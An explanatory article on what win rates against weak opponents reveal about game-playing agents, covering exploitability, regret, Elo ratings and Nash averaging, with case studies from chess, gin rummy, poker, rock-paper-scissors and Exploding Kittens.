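# Win rates against weak opponents: what they show about game-playing agents, and what they miss when the rules are not fixed

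## What a win rate against a simple opponent measures

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game, such as chess, gin rummy or the video game *Street Fighter*. Programmers have written chess programs since the 1950s, and games have remained a popular testing ground because they end in a clear result. The usual grade for an agent is its win rate, the share of games it wins against a stated opponent. That opponent is often very simple, such as a player that picks its moves at random. A win rate is easy to produce, but interpreting it requires knowing the opponent and exactly which game the two programs played.

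### The parts of a match

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns. The first to line up four discs wins, and a full grid with no line of four is a draw. The agent plays one side by following a policy, a rule that gives a column to play, or a probability for each column, in every position. The opponent has its own policy. A third program, the referee, tracks the position, rejects illegal moves and announces the result.

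*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a study of agents that plan with rules written by a language model, lists five functions that express a game's rules in code. They give the starting position, the legal moves in any position, the position that follows a move, whether the game is over, and each player's score. If the printed rules differ from the referee's code, the code determines the result, so its rules are the true ones.

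The state is everything about a position that affects what can happen next. In Connect Four, the state is the grid and the player to move, both of which are visible. In most games, part of the state is harder to see. A chess state includes castling rights, which depend on earlier moves of the king and rooks, so a drawing of the board does not show them. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had language models play chess from such a drawing. When they withheld the list of legal moves in one experiment, they had to switch to a fuller notation called FEN, because the legal moves depend on castling rights. Even FEN does not record earlier positions, although their referee declares a draw when a position occurs five times.

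Players see less of the game's state in card games. *Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) trained agents on a two-player version of Exploding Kittens in which neither player sees the other's hand or the order of the deck. The part of the game an agent can see is called its observation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) also distinguishes the state from the observation in fighting games, where the state is everything the game emulator stores and the observation is a 128-by-100-pixel image.

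### Counting the draws

A common convention counts a draw as half a win, so that "win rate" without further comment means

win rate = (wins + ½ × draws) ÷ games.

Kolasani and colleagues write the same quantity as one half plus the margin of wins over losses divided by twice the number of games. The table shows the results for four of the language models from 2025 that they tested against a random player, in 30 games each.

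| Model | Won (%) | Drawn (%) | Lost (%) | Win rate, draws as half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (low) | 90.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.3 | 90.0 | 6.7 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0.0 | 96.7 | 3.3 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 31.7 |

Qwen2.5-Max never won a game, yet it ranks above DeepSeek-R1, which won nearly a quarter. The referee declared a draw in any game that reached 200 half-moves, and Qwen2.5-Max's games lasted 197 half-moves on average, so most of its score came from reaching that limit. The random player never checkmated DeepSeek-R1, which lost by forfeit when it failed to give a valid reply. Counting only wins would reverse the order of the two models. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani, 2026) counts only wins in gin rummy, where a win means a positive score for the game. Both conventions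 are defensible, but a number from one shouldn't be compared with a number from the other.

### The usual simple opponents

A weak baseline is a simple opponent used to measure an agent's play. The simplest picks uniformly among the legal moves. A script is one step up and follows a short set of fixed rules. The script in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which covers ten strategy board games, gives each action a fixed score and usually plays the highest, but has a one-in-ten chance of choosing at random. Commercial video games come with their own computer opponents. *RTSGameBench* (2026) grades vision-language models by their win rate against the built-in AI of a real-time strategy game at three levels of difficulty, and Ding notes that *Street Fighter* offers eight. Software libraries sometimes supply a ready-made agent, and *Revisiting Regularized Policy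 Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one from the game library Pgx as the opponent in 1,024 matches. When an agent learns by playing, copies saved earlier in its training, called checkpoints, are also convenient opponents. Ananda Kumar describes them as "older, weaker copies of the learner".

A claim that an agent "beats a simple bot" can refer to opponents of very different strength. The Eurogame arena tested three baselines in three-player matches, each against two language models, and kept the opponents, seats and rules the same for every baseline. The average scores were 0.8% for random play, 10.0% for the script, and 44.6% for a search program built on the script's action scores.

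The most obvious reason to use a weak baseline is that it takes little time and computation. A random player needs no training and almost no computing time. Kelidari and colleagues' rule-based gin rummy player gets through 600 games in about two minutes, whereas their language-model opponent took 9 to 27 seconds per move. For the same reason, Ananda Kumar played 1,000 games for each pairing of a trained agent with a simple bot, but only 200 for each pairing with a language model. Simple opponents also don't change. A learning agent compared only with copies of itself will come out even however good or bad it is, while a random player provides the same standard of comparison in any year or laboratory.

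Weak baselines are most useful for catching agents that cannot play at all. Kolasani and colleagues list 35 models that scored 0% against the random player, with every loss caused by a failure to follow instructions. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models, and some lost to random play. Kolasani and colleagues describe their 30 games against the random player as a "cost-effective gating mechanism" for deciding which models go on to play a serious chess engine. Ding treats a run through *Street Fighter*'s twelve computer-controlled characters as a sanity check on whether an agent has learned anything useful from a training method.

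A weak baseline can also check the experimental setup. Kolasani and colleagues ran their random player against the chess engine for 1,000 games at each of four skill levels. The engine won easily, and the random player rated below every language model they had rated against the engine, though not far below the weakest. If the random player had done well, the setup would almost certainly have been at fault.

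How much a good score shows about an agent also depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, no strategy averages better than even against a random player. *SocialGym* (2026) measured how far language models rate above random play in Elo points, where the gap between two players predicts their results. The median model stood 205 points above random in games of hidden roles, which in a two-player game would mean an expected score of about 76%. In a group of simple matrix games that included rock-paper-scissors, the gap was 10 points, or about 51%. Luck also narrows the gap between strong and weak players' scores. The best of Ananda Kumar's five initial learning methods won 84.1% of its games against random play late in training, in a game where one unlucky draw from the deck can end the game. Kelidari and colleagues' gin rummy agents beat a random player more than 99% of the time, but the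 higher figure doesn't show that they are better agents.

None of these opponents searches for an agent's weaknesses. Kelidari and colleagues warn that random play and past checkpoints "can flatter a mediocre agent", and Ding has a similar reservation about built-in AI. Exploitability (how much an agent would lose to its best response, the opponent best suited to beat it) and regret (how much value its individual moves give away) are separate quantities. A weak baseline is a sensible first check, but problems arise when it is the only one.

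### Seeds, protocol and luck

Shuffled decks, dice and random players all depend on random number generators, and a seed is the number that starts one. The same seed brings up the same deals again, so two agents can face identical luck. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) tests every checkpoint on the same 50 seeds with the same partner, because on a handful of seeds a checkpoint can look like the new best merely through favourable starts. (Researchers also use "seed" for the number that starts a training run. Two runs of one recipe with different training seeds produce two different agents.)

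Reusing the same random draws can produce duplicate games, which makes a difference in wins look better supported than it is. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a Connect Four agent that won 75 and 65 games out of 180. The ten extra wins were identical move for move, so they provided only one piece of evidence.

The protocol sets who moves first, the time limits, the opponent, the version of the game, and what an agent may recompute during play. In 612,500 games between Ananda Kumar's agents, the first player won 63.4%, so an agent that always moved first would look much stronger than an equally good agent that never did. Alternating who moves first removes this bias. Aguilar Martín checks for remaining bias by having the same planner, with the correct rules, play against itself. A win rate far from 50% would suggest an unfair start or an unequal search budget.

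A tester pins any of these things by fixing it in advance and publishing it in enough detail for others to run the same test. Saying "we used the latest version of the game" does not pin the version. *AlphaDefect* (2026), on an agent for the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, pins the game and the simulator for one of its experiments by giving both version numbers and the exact revision of the simulator's code.

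Even when every condition of a test is fixed, the measured win rate depends partly on luck because the number of games is limited. Researchers express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range around the measured rate computed by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. Kelidari and colleagues' best agent won 34.2% of 2,000 games against their rule-based expert, give or take 2.1 points, so its true win rate against that expert plausibly lies between about 32% and 36%. The interval accounts only for luck in the games, and a different opponent or reading of the rules can change the win rate by much more.

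### How the rules come unpinned

Even in a game as well known as chess, the rules can vary in practice with the agent, the referee, and the protocol between them.

An agent may have learned or been told an incomplete version of the rules. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) describes a language model playing LS20, a game in which a bar on the screen shows how many moves are left. The model measured the bar seventeen times. Eight measurements suggested that each move uses up four cells of the bar and three contradicted this, but the model built the four-cell rule into its route planner anyway. The planner predicted that a 45-action plan would finish with eight cells to spare, but the game ended at action 22. The error might have been in the rule, where it applied or the measurement, and the model had tested none of these before committing to the plan. This failure was visible, but an agent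 can also lack a rule that rarely comes up and win many games before anyone notices.

The simulator that runs the game may also differ from the published rules. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits a benchmark in which programs defend a simulated computer network. One report filed with the benchmark's maintainers said that, for some defenders, the simulator did not track the cost of an action called Restore, which the report names as the only defensive action with a cost. The maintainers replied that they would probably correct the documentation and leave the code alone, since changing the code would make it impossible to compare agents after the competition. That decision is reasonable, but anyone who had relied on the earlier documentation had a slightly different game in mind. The audit also notes an open complaint that setting the seed does not reach some of the simulator's random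 generators, so a published seed may not reproduce the same game.

Small differences like these are hard to spot from a win rate. One of the *AlphaDefect* researchers trained an agent in a rewritten version of the game's rules and compared its results there with its results in the real game. Even after a frame-by-frame check, the rewrite applied some effects in the wrong order and got details of three cards and relics wrong. On 1,000 shared seeds, the agent won 11 games only in the rewrite and 19 only in the real game. These 30 differences partly cancelled out, so the two win rates were less than one percentage point apart.

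Finally, the protocol may leave open a choice that changes the result, even when the agent and referee agree on every rule. In Kolasani and colleagues' standard setup, a language model has to use separate commands to get the board and the legal moves before it moves. In that setup, o4-mini on its low reasoning setting had a win rate of 73.3% against the random player. Its win rate was 96.7% when the prompt already included the board and the legal moves. Thirty games per setting is not many, but a 23-point gap is large for the same model playing chess against the same opponent.

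How to handle illegal moves is another such choice. Kolasani and colleagues' referee declares a loss after three invalid attempts. Ananda Kumar's test replaced the illegal move with another one and played on. In one of Luan and colleagues' Connect Four games, an agent tried to play in a full column, used up its three attempts, and had a disc dropped for it in the leftmost column. Either of two other columns would have won immediately, but the agent went on to lose. The tester also chooses how to turn a policy into a move. If the policy gives probabilities, the tester can draw a move at random according to them or always take the most likely one, and *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) points out that these can be two different policies. It adds that test software may be described as deterministic but draw at random on every step, so the only way to be sure is to read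 the code.

Readers therefore need to know the opponent and the rules to interpret a win rate. *RuleSmith* (2026), which uses language models to balance the rules of a strategy game, reports that in every setup listed, its players won 100% of their games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The games were played with rule settings that the same language model had tuned.

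## Why a high win rate does not imply sound play

A perfect score against a random player is weak evidence of how an agent would do against other opponents, even when everyone agrees on the rules. A policy is sound if no opponent can beat it on average, but a win rate only measures how the agent does against one opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays paper wins every game against an opponent that always plays rock, yet loses every game to one that always plays scissors.

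### Best response, equilibrium, exploitability and regret

The definitions apply to two-player zero-sum games, where one player gains whatever the other loses. Win rates fit this description if a draw counts as half a win, because the two players' rates then add up to 1. The expected win rate of an agent with policy σ against an opponent with policy τ is written u(σ, τ).

The opponent's best response to σ is the policy τ that makes u(σ, τ) as low as possible. When each player's policy is a best response to the other's, neither can gain by changing alone, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Every equilibrium of such a game gives the agent the same expected result, the value of the game:

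v = max_σ min_τ u(σ, τ) = min_τ max_σ u(σ, τ)

In the first expression, the agent commits to a policy and the opponent picks the best reply. In the second, the opponent commits first. Because the two expressions are equal, an agent with an equilibrium policy loses nothing if the opponent knows the whole policy. Such a policy earns at least v on average against any opponent, a property that *Student of Games* (2021) describes as "perfect defence". If each player takes each seat equally often, v is ½.

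Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define it as the value of the game minus the policy's worst result:

ex(σ) = v − min_τ u(σ, τ)

Regret compares an agent's result with the best available one while holding the opponent fixed:

regret(σ, τ) = max_σ′ u(σ′, τ) − u(σ, τ)

The regret of a move is the value of the best move in the position minus that move's value, assuming perfect play from then on.

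An agent's win rate against a baseline b can't be lower than its worst result, so ex(σ) ≥ v − u(σ, b). If v is ½ and the agent wins 30% of its games against the baseline, its exploitability is at least 0.2. If it wins 50% or more, the inequality sets no useful limit, because exploitability is never negative. A win rate below v therefore proves that an agent is exploitable, but even a win rate of 100% doesn't prove that it isn't.

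### Rock-paper-scissors, worked through

Take a baseline that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An agent that always plays paper beats the rocks, draws with the papers and loses to the scissors, so its win rate is

½ × 1 + ¼ × ½ + ¼ × 0 = 0.625.

By the same arithmetic, always playing rock earns 0.5 and always playing scissors earns 0.375. Any mixture of the three moves earns a weighted average of their scores, so no agent can do better than the 0.625 earned by always playing paper, which is the best response to this baseline. An agent that picks uniformly at random earns 0.5.

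| Agent | Against the baseline | Against always rock | Against always paper | Against always scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.625 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always rock | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The baseline itself | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.125 |

"Always paper" has the best win rate in the first column and zero regret against the baseline. But it loses every game to an opponent that plays scissors, so its exploitability is the highest possible in this game and four times the baseline's. Uniform play has a regret of 0.125 against the baseline and an exploitability of zero. "Always rock" has the same win rate against the baseline as uniform play, even though it is as exploitable as "always paper".

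An agent that plays paper with probability p and otherwise chooses uniformly scores 0.5 + 0.125p against the baseline but only 0.5 − 0.5p against "always scissors". Each point of win rate it gains against the baseline lowers its worst-case win rate by four points. A developer who keeps whichever version does best against the baseline will end up with p = 1.

Johanson and colleagues found the same reversal in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They watched several poker programs play, typically for five million hands each, and computed a best response to a simplified model of each one. The response tailored to A60, a failed earlier experiment, won 2,170 millibets per hand against it. A millibet is a thousandth of the small bet, and a player that always folds loses 750 per hand. This response lost to all seven other programs it faced, by 305 to 701 millibets per hand. CFR5, a program that played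 close to an equilibrium, lost to none of them but won only 93 per hand from A60, so a test against A60 alone would rank it far below the tailored response.

### Errors in positions the opponent never reaches

The expected win rate is a sum over every way the game could go:

u(σ, τ) = Σ_z P_agent(z) × P_opponent(z) × P_chance(z) × result(z)

Here z is one complete game, and the three probabilities are those of the agent's moves, the opponent's moves and the cards or dice. If the opponent never makes a certain move, every game containing that move adds nothing to the sum. The agent could resign in response to that move and its win rate would stay the same. If games against the opponent reach some set of positions with probability q, changing how the agent plays there can change its win rate by at most q.

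A random player can make any legal move, so q is never zero, but it can be tiny. Early in a game of Connect Four, a random player follows one particular line of five moves once in 7⁵ = 16,807 tries. If that line defeats the agent by force, the flaw lowers the agent's win rate against the random player by at most 0.006 percentage points, but a prepared opponent can play the line in every game. A random player can also fail to reach a position that is just one move away. If an agent leaves it a single winning column out of seven, the random player misses that column six times out of seven.

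Some positions that the agent never reached in testing are harmless. If the agent's own moves always avoid a position, no opponent can force it to play there, so an error there does not make it more exploitable. The dangerous positions are those that went untested only because of the opponent's choices.

The same argument applies to mistakes about the rules. In chess, when a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it on the next move as if it had advanced only one. This capture is called en passant. An agent whose model of the rules lacks it will choose the same moves in most positions as an agent with the correct rules. If the agent makes a two-square advance that allows a strong en passant capture, a random opponent will usually play something else, so the error can easily go unnoticed in a sample of games.

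*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in Go that involves both kinds of mistake. The researchers trained an agent through self-play with the AlphaZero method. Without searching ahead, it won every game against two established Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go. They then trained an opponent to beat it, which kept playing until the board was almost full. Both sides then passed, which ended the game, and the agent lost a position that its network had rated as a certain win. The researchers' best guess is that the agent had seen such boards only at the very start of its training. The loss also depended on a scoring rule. Human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for the agent, but most Go software, including theirs, doesn't do this.

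Weak opponents can be as good as strong ones at reaching unusual positions. When Johanson and colleagues wanted to observe how a poker program played, they got the best spread of situations by pairing it with a trivial opponent that called and raised with equal probability. With near-equilibrium opponents, they needed considerably more hands. But a weak opponent often fails to punish the errors an agent makes in such positions, so those errors appear in a record of the moves but not in the win rate.

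### Scores near the ceiling

No agent can score higher against an opponent than a best response does. This maximum is 62.5% against the biased rock-paper-scissors player and very close to 100% against a random player in chess. Agents near the maximum have similar scores, even if some are far stronger than others.

The Elo rating system, which chess federations use, gives a rough idea of how much strength this can hide. If a player's expected score is p, Elo puts the gap in rating at

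D = 400 × log₁₀(p ÷ (1 − p)).

Raising a win rate from 50% to 51% takes 7 Elo points, while raising it from 98% to 99% takes 122. To have a four-in-five chance of telling an agent that wins 98% of its games from one that wins 99%, a tester needs about 2,300 games for each. If both agents instead played an opponent as strong as the weaker of the two, Elo predicts that they would score 50% and 67%, and about 130 games each would be enough.

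Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, report both kinds of score for ten agents that play the strategy game *StarCraft II*. One is the win rate against a built-in bot called very_hard, and the other is an Elo rating from matches against that bot and six trained agents. The four agents that won 75%, 82%, 88% and 92% of their games against the bot had ratings of 1171, 1280, 1380 and 1425, so the two measures agreed on their order. Above that they came apart. An agent that won 94% was rated 1545, while one that won 95% was rated 1485. The 98% agent, at 1548, ranked below another 95% agent at 1578, although those two ratings are close enough that their order could be luck. Then came AlphaStar Final, a much more heavily trained agent, with 100% against the bot and a rating of 2968. Two percentage points on the bot separated it from an agent 1,420 rating points weaker.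 (The exact size of that gap means little, because an agent that wins every game could have any sufficiently high rating.)

Mathieu and colleagues used games against the bot to tune settings and discard unpromising agents, because those games took far fewer resources to run. They then tested finished agents against the full set of opponents. This division makes sense because, in their results, win rates against the bot ranked the weaker agents well.

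### Agents that beat one another in a circle

Testing against a stronger opponent lowers win rates and leaves room for better agents to score higher, but it may still rank agents in the wrong order. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the published results of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A version that used only its policy network, which suggests moves, won every game against an older program called Zen. A version that used only its value network, which judges positions, won 40% against Zen. The first version looks much stronger by this measure, but the second won 70% of the games between them.

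Elo can't represent this circle because it gives each agent a single number and predicts every result from the difference between two numbers. In rock-paper-scissors, the three fixed choices all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between paper and rock. Balduzzi and colleagues show that ratings can reproduce a table of results only if the log-odds cancel around every circle of three agents:

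log(p_ij ÷ p_ji) + log(p_jk ÷ p_kj) + log(p_ki ÷ p_ik) = 0

where p_ij is the probability that agent i beats agent j. When they fitted Elo to eight Go programs, including these three, it gave the value-network version a 41% chance against the policy-network version and a 58% chance against Zen. It named the wrong favourite both times. They also built an extended rating with two extra numbers per agent to track circular relationships, and it got all three favourites right.

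Ratings also depend on who is in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. No player is better overall, and each player's average log-odds of winning is zero. Adding an identical copy of C raises B's average to 1.15 and lowers A's to −1.15, although neither A nor B has changed. A developer who tests against five near-identical scripts likewise counts one opponent five times.

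Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy called Nash averaging, which treats the evaluation as a game. Two imaginary players each choose a mixture of agents from the pool, and the payoff is the expected log-odds that one mixture's agent beats the other's. This game has an equilibrium, a mixture that no other mixture beats on average. If there are several, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Each agent's score is its expected log-odds against that mixture. In the example with A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each a weight of one third. When the copy of C is added, the two copies split C's third and every score stays at zero. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and the rest of the pool is scored only on how it does against that agent, so wins over weak opponents can no longer inflate anyone's score.

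Nash averaging also has drawbacks. A small change in the measured results can make scores jump, and in one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, an agent tied for first place abruptly falls well behind. With this method, the evaluator no longer chooses the opponents, but Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the scores are only as good as the data. If no agent in the pool can exploit another agent's weakness, that agent's score won't reflect it. *Deviation Ratings* (2025), which proposes a more general method, notes that Nash averaging is defined only for two-player zero-sum games.

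The evidence suggests that ordinary ratings work fairly well despite circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) studied nine games and found that strategies differ in overall strength, with circles among strategies of similar strength. Circles are most common at middling strength and rarer at both extremes, which gives the spinning-top shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in records of human games. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that real game data violate Elo's assumptions, but that Elo still predicts results well. A rating is therefore a reasonable way to predict an ordinary match, but it is much less useful for finding the one opponent that beats an otherwise strong agent, because that opponent is an exception to the general pattern.

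### The case for beating weak players

An unexploitable policy can have a mediocre win rate. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, the rules for a contest between rock-paper-scissors programs, Billings (1999) told programmers not to enter a uniformly random player because it was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". Billings distinguished optimal play, which can't lose on average, from "maximal" play, which takes risks to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. The contest ranked the same entries in two ways. One was a round robin that counted the size of each victory, which rewarded programs that beat weak entries by large margins. The other repeatedly eliminated the lowest finishers until only strong programs were left. In a later online contest with matches of 1,000 rounds, the best entries win about 80% to 90% of their matches and random players win about half, according to RPS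 Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, since uniform play there gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes. In most games an equilibrium policy wins something when the opponent errs, but it may win much less than it could. Timbers and colleagues played a near-equilibrium player against a weak learned agent and found that the near-equilibrium player took 87% of the possible winnings in Liar's Dice but only 30% in Leduc poker, a very small poker game. By their calculation, the learned agent was slightly more exploitable than a random player in both games. An agent's results against even a nearly perfect opponent can therefore understate how exploitable the agent is, because that opponent does not try to exploit its particular weaknesses.

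In some games, exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong agents from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess agent with a single losing line has the same exploitability as an agent that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest measuring how much training an attacker needs to find a win, which would separate the two.

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, argue that neither average return nor exploitability is generally enough on its own to evaluate an agent. Their benchmark uses 43 programs, most of them from Billings's first contest and some deliberately weak. A match lasts 1,000 throws, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. Programs can look for patterns in their opponent's earlier throws. An agent's population return is its average result per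 match against a program drawn at random from the 43. Its within-population exploitability is the most that any of the 43 wins from it. The combined score is population return minus within-population exploitability.

| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (contest winner) | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| PopRL (learning agent) | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
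| BioPic | 196.4 | 36.7 | 159.7 |
| PhasenBott | 232.3 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Uniform random | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Always rock | −610.2 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.2 |

PhasenBott has a higher return than BioPic but a lower combined score, because one opponent beats it by more than 100 points. Uniform play is very hard to exploit but wins nothing on average. Its measured exploitability of 9.3 comes mostly from taking the largest of many noisy results. Greenberg does well on both measures because it predicts its opponents while staying hard to predict.

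The combined score weights its components equally, but Lanctot and colleagues say other settings may call for different weights. The exploitability figure is too low for most of the programs. When the researchers trained learning algorithms against each program separately, the best attacker won 420 points on average, compared with 316 for the best opponent in the pool.

Designers can also choose a policy between an equilibrium and a best response. In poker, Johanson and colleagues computed policies for an opponent that follows a known model with probability p and may otherwise do anything. At p = 0 this gives an equilibrium policy, and at p = 1 a best response to the model. They proved that no policy can win more against the model than one computed this way without being more exploitable. For A60 they chose p so that the policy's exploitability in their simplified version of the game was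 about 100 millibets per hand. This policy won 582 millibets per hand from A60, six times as much as CFR5 did, and never lost more than 45 to any other program. Its average over the eight programs was 78, compared with 56 for CFR5 and −142 for the pure best response to A60.

Other methods make the choice during play. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes an agent that starts with an equilibrium policy and begins to exploit its opponent only once the observed moves differ enough from equilibrium play. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) study methods that exploit weak play while guaranteeing a minimum result. In their version, an agent with only an approximate equilibrium policy can use that policy's worst result as the minimum.

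### When average performance is the right target

If the opponents are known in advance and won't adapt to the agent, its average result against them is the right thing to measure. An entrant in Billings's round robin was in roughly this position, knowing that weak programs would take part and that every program would retain no data from earlier matches. Guarding against a best response that no opponent will play would only lose points. The average must weight opponents by how often the agent will meet them, and a single random player or script rarely represents a real field.

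The population of opponents also has to stay the same for a high win rate to last. Lanctot and colleagues trained a learning agent against their programs until it won about 220 points per match. When they trained it on 33 of the programs and tested it on the other ten, it won only 120 to 130. In poker, Johanson and colleagues built two adaptive players that switched between counter-strategies. One used pure best responses, and the other used more cautious counter-strategies. The best-response player did well on average against the four programs they had prepared for, but entirely because it won heavily against one of them. It did badly against two programs from other developers, while the cautious player beat both by more than a near-equilibrium program did.

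Worst-case measures make more sense when opponents can study the agent, choose whether to play it, or copy a winning line from one another. They also suit claims about how well an agent plays the game itself, since such claims cover untested opponents.

With three or more players, or when players can gain together, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a minimum result. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) explains that such games can have many equilibria, and a player who follows one may do badly when the others follow a different one. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that testing against a population of opponents may be the only satisfying way to evaluate an agent in games such as Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game.

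## Experiments that change the opponent

Two agents can score alike against one opponent and very differently against another, as the rock-paper-scissors example showed. Researchers can find out how much this matters in a real game by changing the opponent while keeping the agents, rules and scoring the same. Recent studies of gin rummy, Exploding Kittens and chess allow this comparison.

### A fixed expert for gin rummy

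In gin rummy, each player holds ten cards and tries to arrange them into sets of one rank and runs in one suit. The leftover cards are called deadwood. On each turn, a player draws a card and discards one. A player with ten points of deadwood or less may end the game by knocking, and scores the difference between the two players' deadwood. If the opponent's deadwood is no larger, the opponent scores instead. A player with no deadwood can declare gin, which earns a bonus.

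Kelidari and colleagues wanted an opponent that was much stronger than random play and would never change. Their expert finds the best arrangement of its hand by checking every valid combination of sets and runs. It follows fixed rules for everything else. It takes the face-up card only if that lowers its deadwood. It discards the card that leaves the least deadwood, and in a tie it discards the most valuable one. It knocks as soon as it can, and declares gin only when it can do so without waiting. It ignores what the opponent might be holding.

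The expert won 99.5% of its games against random play, about the same as the trained agents. It won 70.2% against the researchers' best earlier agent, which they trained through self-play and call the champion. The table shows how several agents did against the expert and the champion. PPO and TRPO are learning algorithms that limit each change to the policy in different ways.

| Agent | Win rate against the champion (%) | Win rate against the expert (%) |
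|---|---|---|
| PPO, two million training steps | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| TRPO, two million training steps | 50.5 | 22.5 |
| The champion | 50 (by symmetry) | about 30 |
| Final agent | 51.4 | 34.2 |

Against the champion, the TRPO agent and the final agent look equally good. Against the expert, they are almost 12 points apart, too large a gap to be explained by luck in the games. A developer who tested only against the champion would have missed nearly all of that difference.

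Kelidari and colleagues also varied the reward that agents received in training. An agent trained with a reward that favoured knocking knocked in 97% of its games against random play and won 99.4% of them. Another, trained with a reward that favoured gin, declared gin in 22% of its games and won 98.3%. The two agents play very differently, but their win rates are only about one point apart. The study's broad comparisons used 400 to 600 games each, so the gap is probably four to seven games and could be due to chance.

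Against the expert, the difference in style disappeared. Even agents that earned three times as much for gin as for a knock declared gin in fewer than 1% of games. The games against random play alone would have given the wrong idea of how these agents play against good opponents.

The researchers then changed one of the expert's own rules so that it held out for gin. Its win rate against the champion fell from 70% to 15%. Against a random player, the altered expert ended 96% of its games with gin, so it must have won at least that share, and its win rate fell by no more than about 3.5 points.

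The expert is a heuristic, a set of sensible rules that nobody has shown to be the best. Kelidari and colleagues call a win rate against it "a fixed yardstick, not a distance from perfect play". They assumed from the start that knocking early was a good strategy. The evidence for this came later, from the altered expert's losses and the trained agents' tendency not to go for gin.

No agent trained against the expert, but the researchers tested each run against it at intervals and kept the version with the highest win rate. In nine runs with frequent tests, the best version's win rate was on average 2.5 points higher than the last version's. Part of that gap may be luck, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to exceed the last even when the agent hasn't changed. The researchers measured their final agent again over 2,000 games, and they caution that the result is still somewhat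 optimistic. They might have kept a different version if they had tested against a different strong opponent.

Even so, games against the expert give a lower bound on the agents' exploitability, which games against a random player cannot, because the agents win less than half of their games against the expert. Draws seem to be rare, since the champion's 30% and the expert's 70% add up to about 100%. The final agent wins 34.2% of its games, so its exploitability is at least 0.16.

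The agents also had all the information they needed to do better. The expert looks only at its own hand and the top discard. Each agent can see its own hand and the top discard too, so an agent that copied the expert would win about half its games. The upper limit for a player that cannot see the hidden cards is unknown. A search program that could see them won up to 85% of its games against the expert, while the same program won at most 26% without seeing them.

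### Five training recipes for Exploding Kittens

Ananda Kumar studied a two-player version of Exploding Kittens in which the draw pile contains one Exploding Kitten. A player who draws it loses unless they hold a Defuse card. The study compares agents from five training recipes over 1.33 million games.

In four of the recipes, a new agent began by copying the moves of six "teachers". Under every recipe, the agent then played 1.25 million games against a pool of opponents. The pool began with fixed opponents, and the training program added a frozen copy of the learning agent every 10,000 games. These copies eventually made up most of the pool. To counteract this, a recipe called A-plus restricted the choice to fixed opponents 40% of the time. Recipe A was the same but without this restriction.

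The 20 best agents played each other in a playoff, with 2,000 games per pair. They also played four outside opponents: a random player, a hand-written bot, and the language models Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The table shows the average for each recipe's agents.

| Recipe | Teachers | Agents in playoff | Against random (%) | Against the bot (%) | Against language models (%) | Average playoff rank |
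|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | Five algorithms and the bot | 3 | 93.9 | 97.3 | 92.7 | 17.7 |
| A | Five algorithms and the bot | 5 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 85.2 | 14.0 |
| B-grpo | Six versions from one algorithm, GRPO | 9 | 89.6 | 93.2 | 88.4 | 5.4 |
| B-ppo | Six versions from one algorithm, PPO | 1 | 85.9 | 91.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| D | None | 2 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 87.6 | 10.0 |

A-plus did best against all four outside opponents, but its agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff. The last-place agent scored highest against the random player, at 94.4%. The playoff winner, from B-grpo, beat all 19 rivals, but 12 of them did better than it did against the random player.

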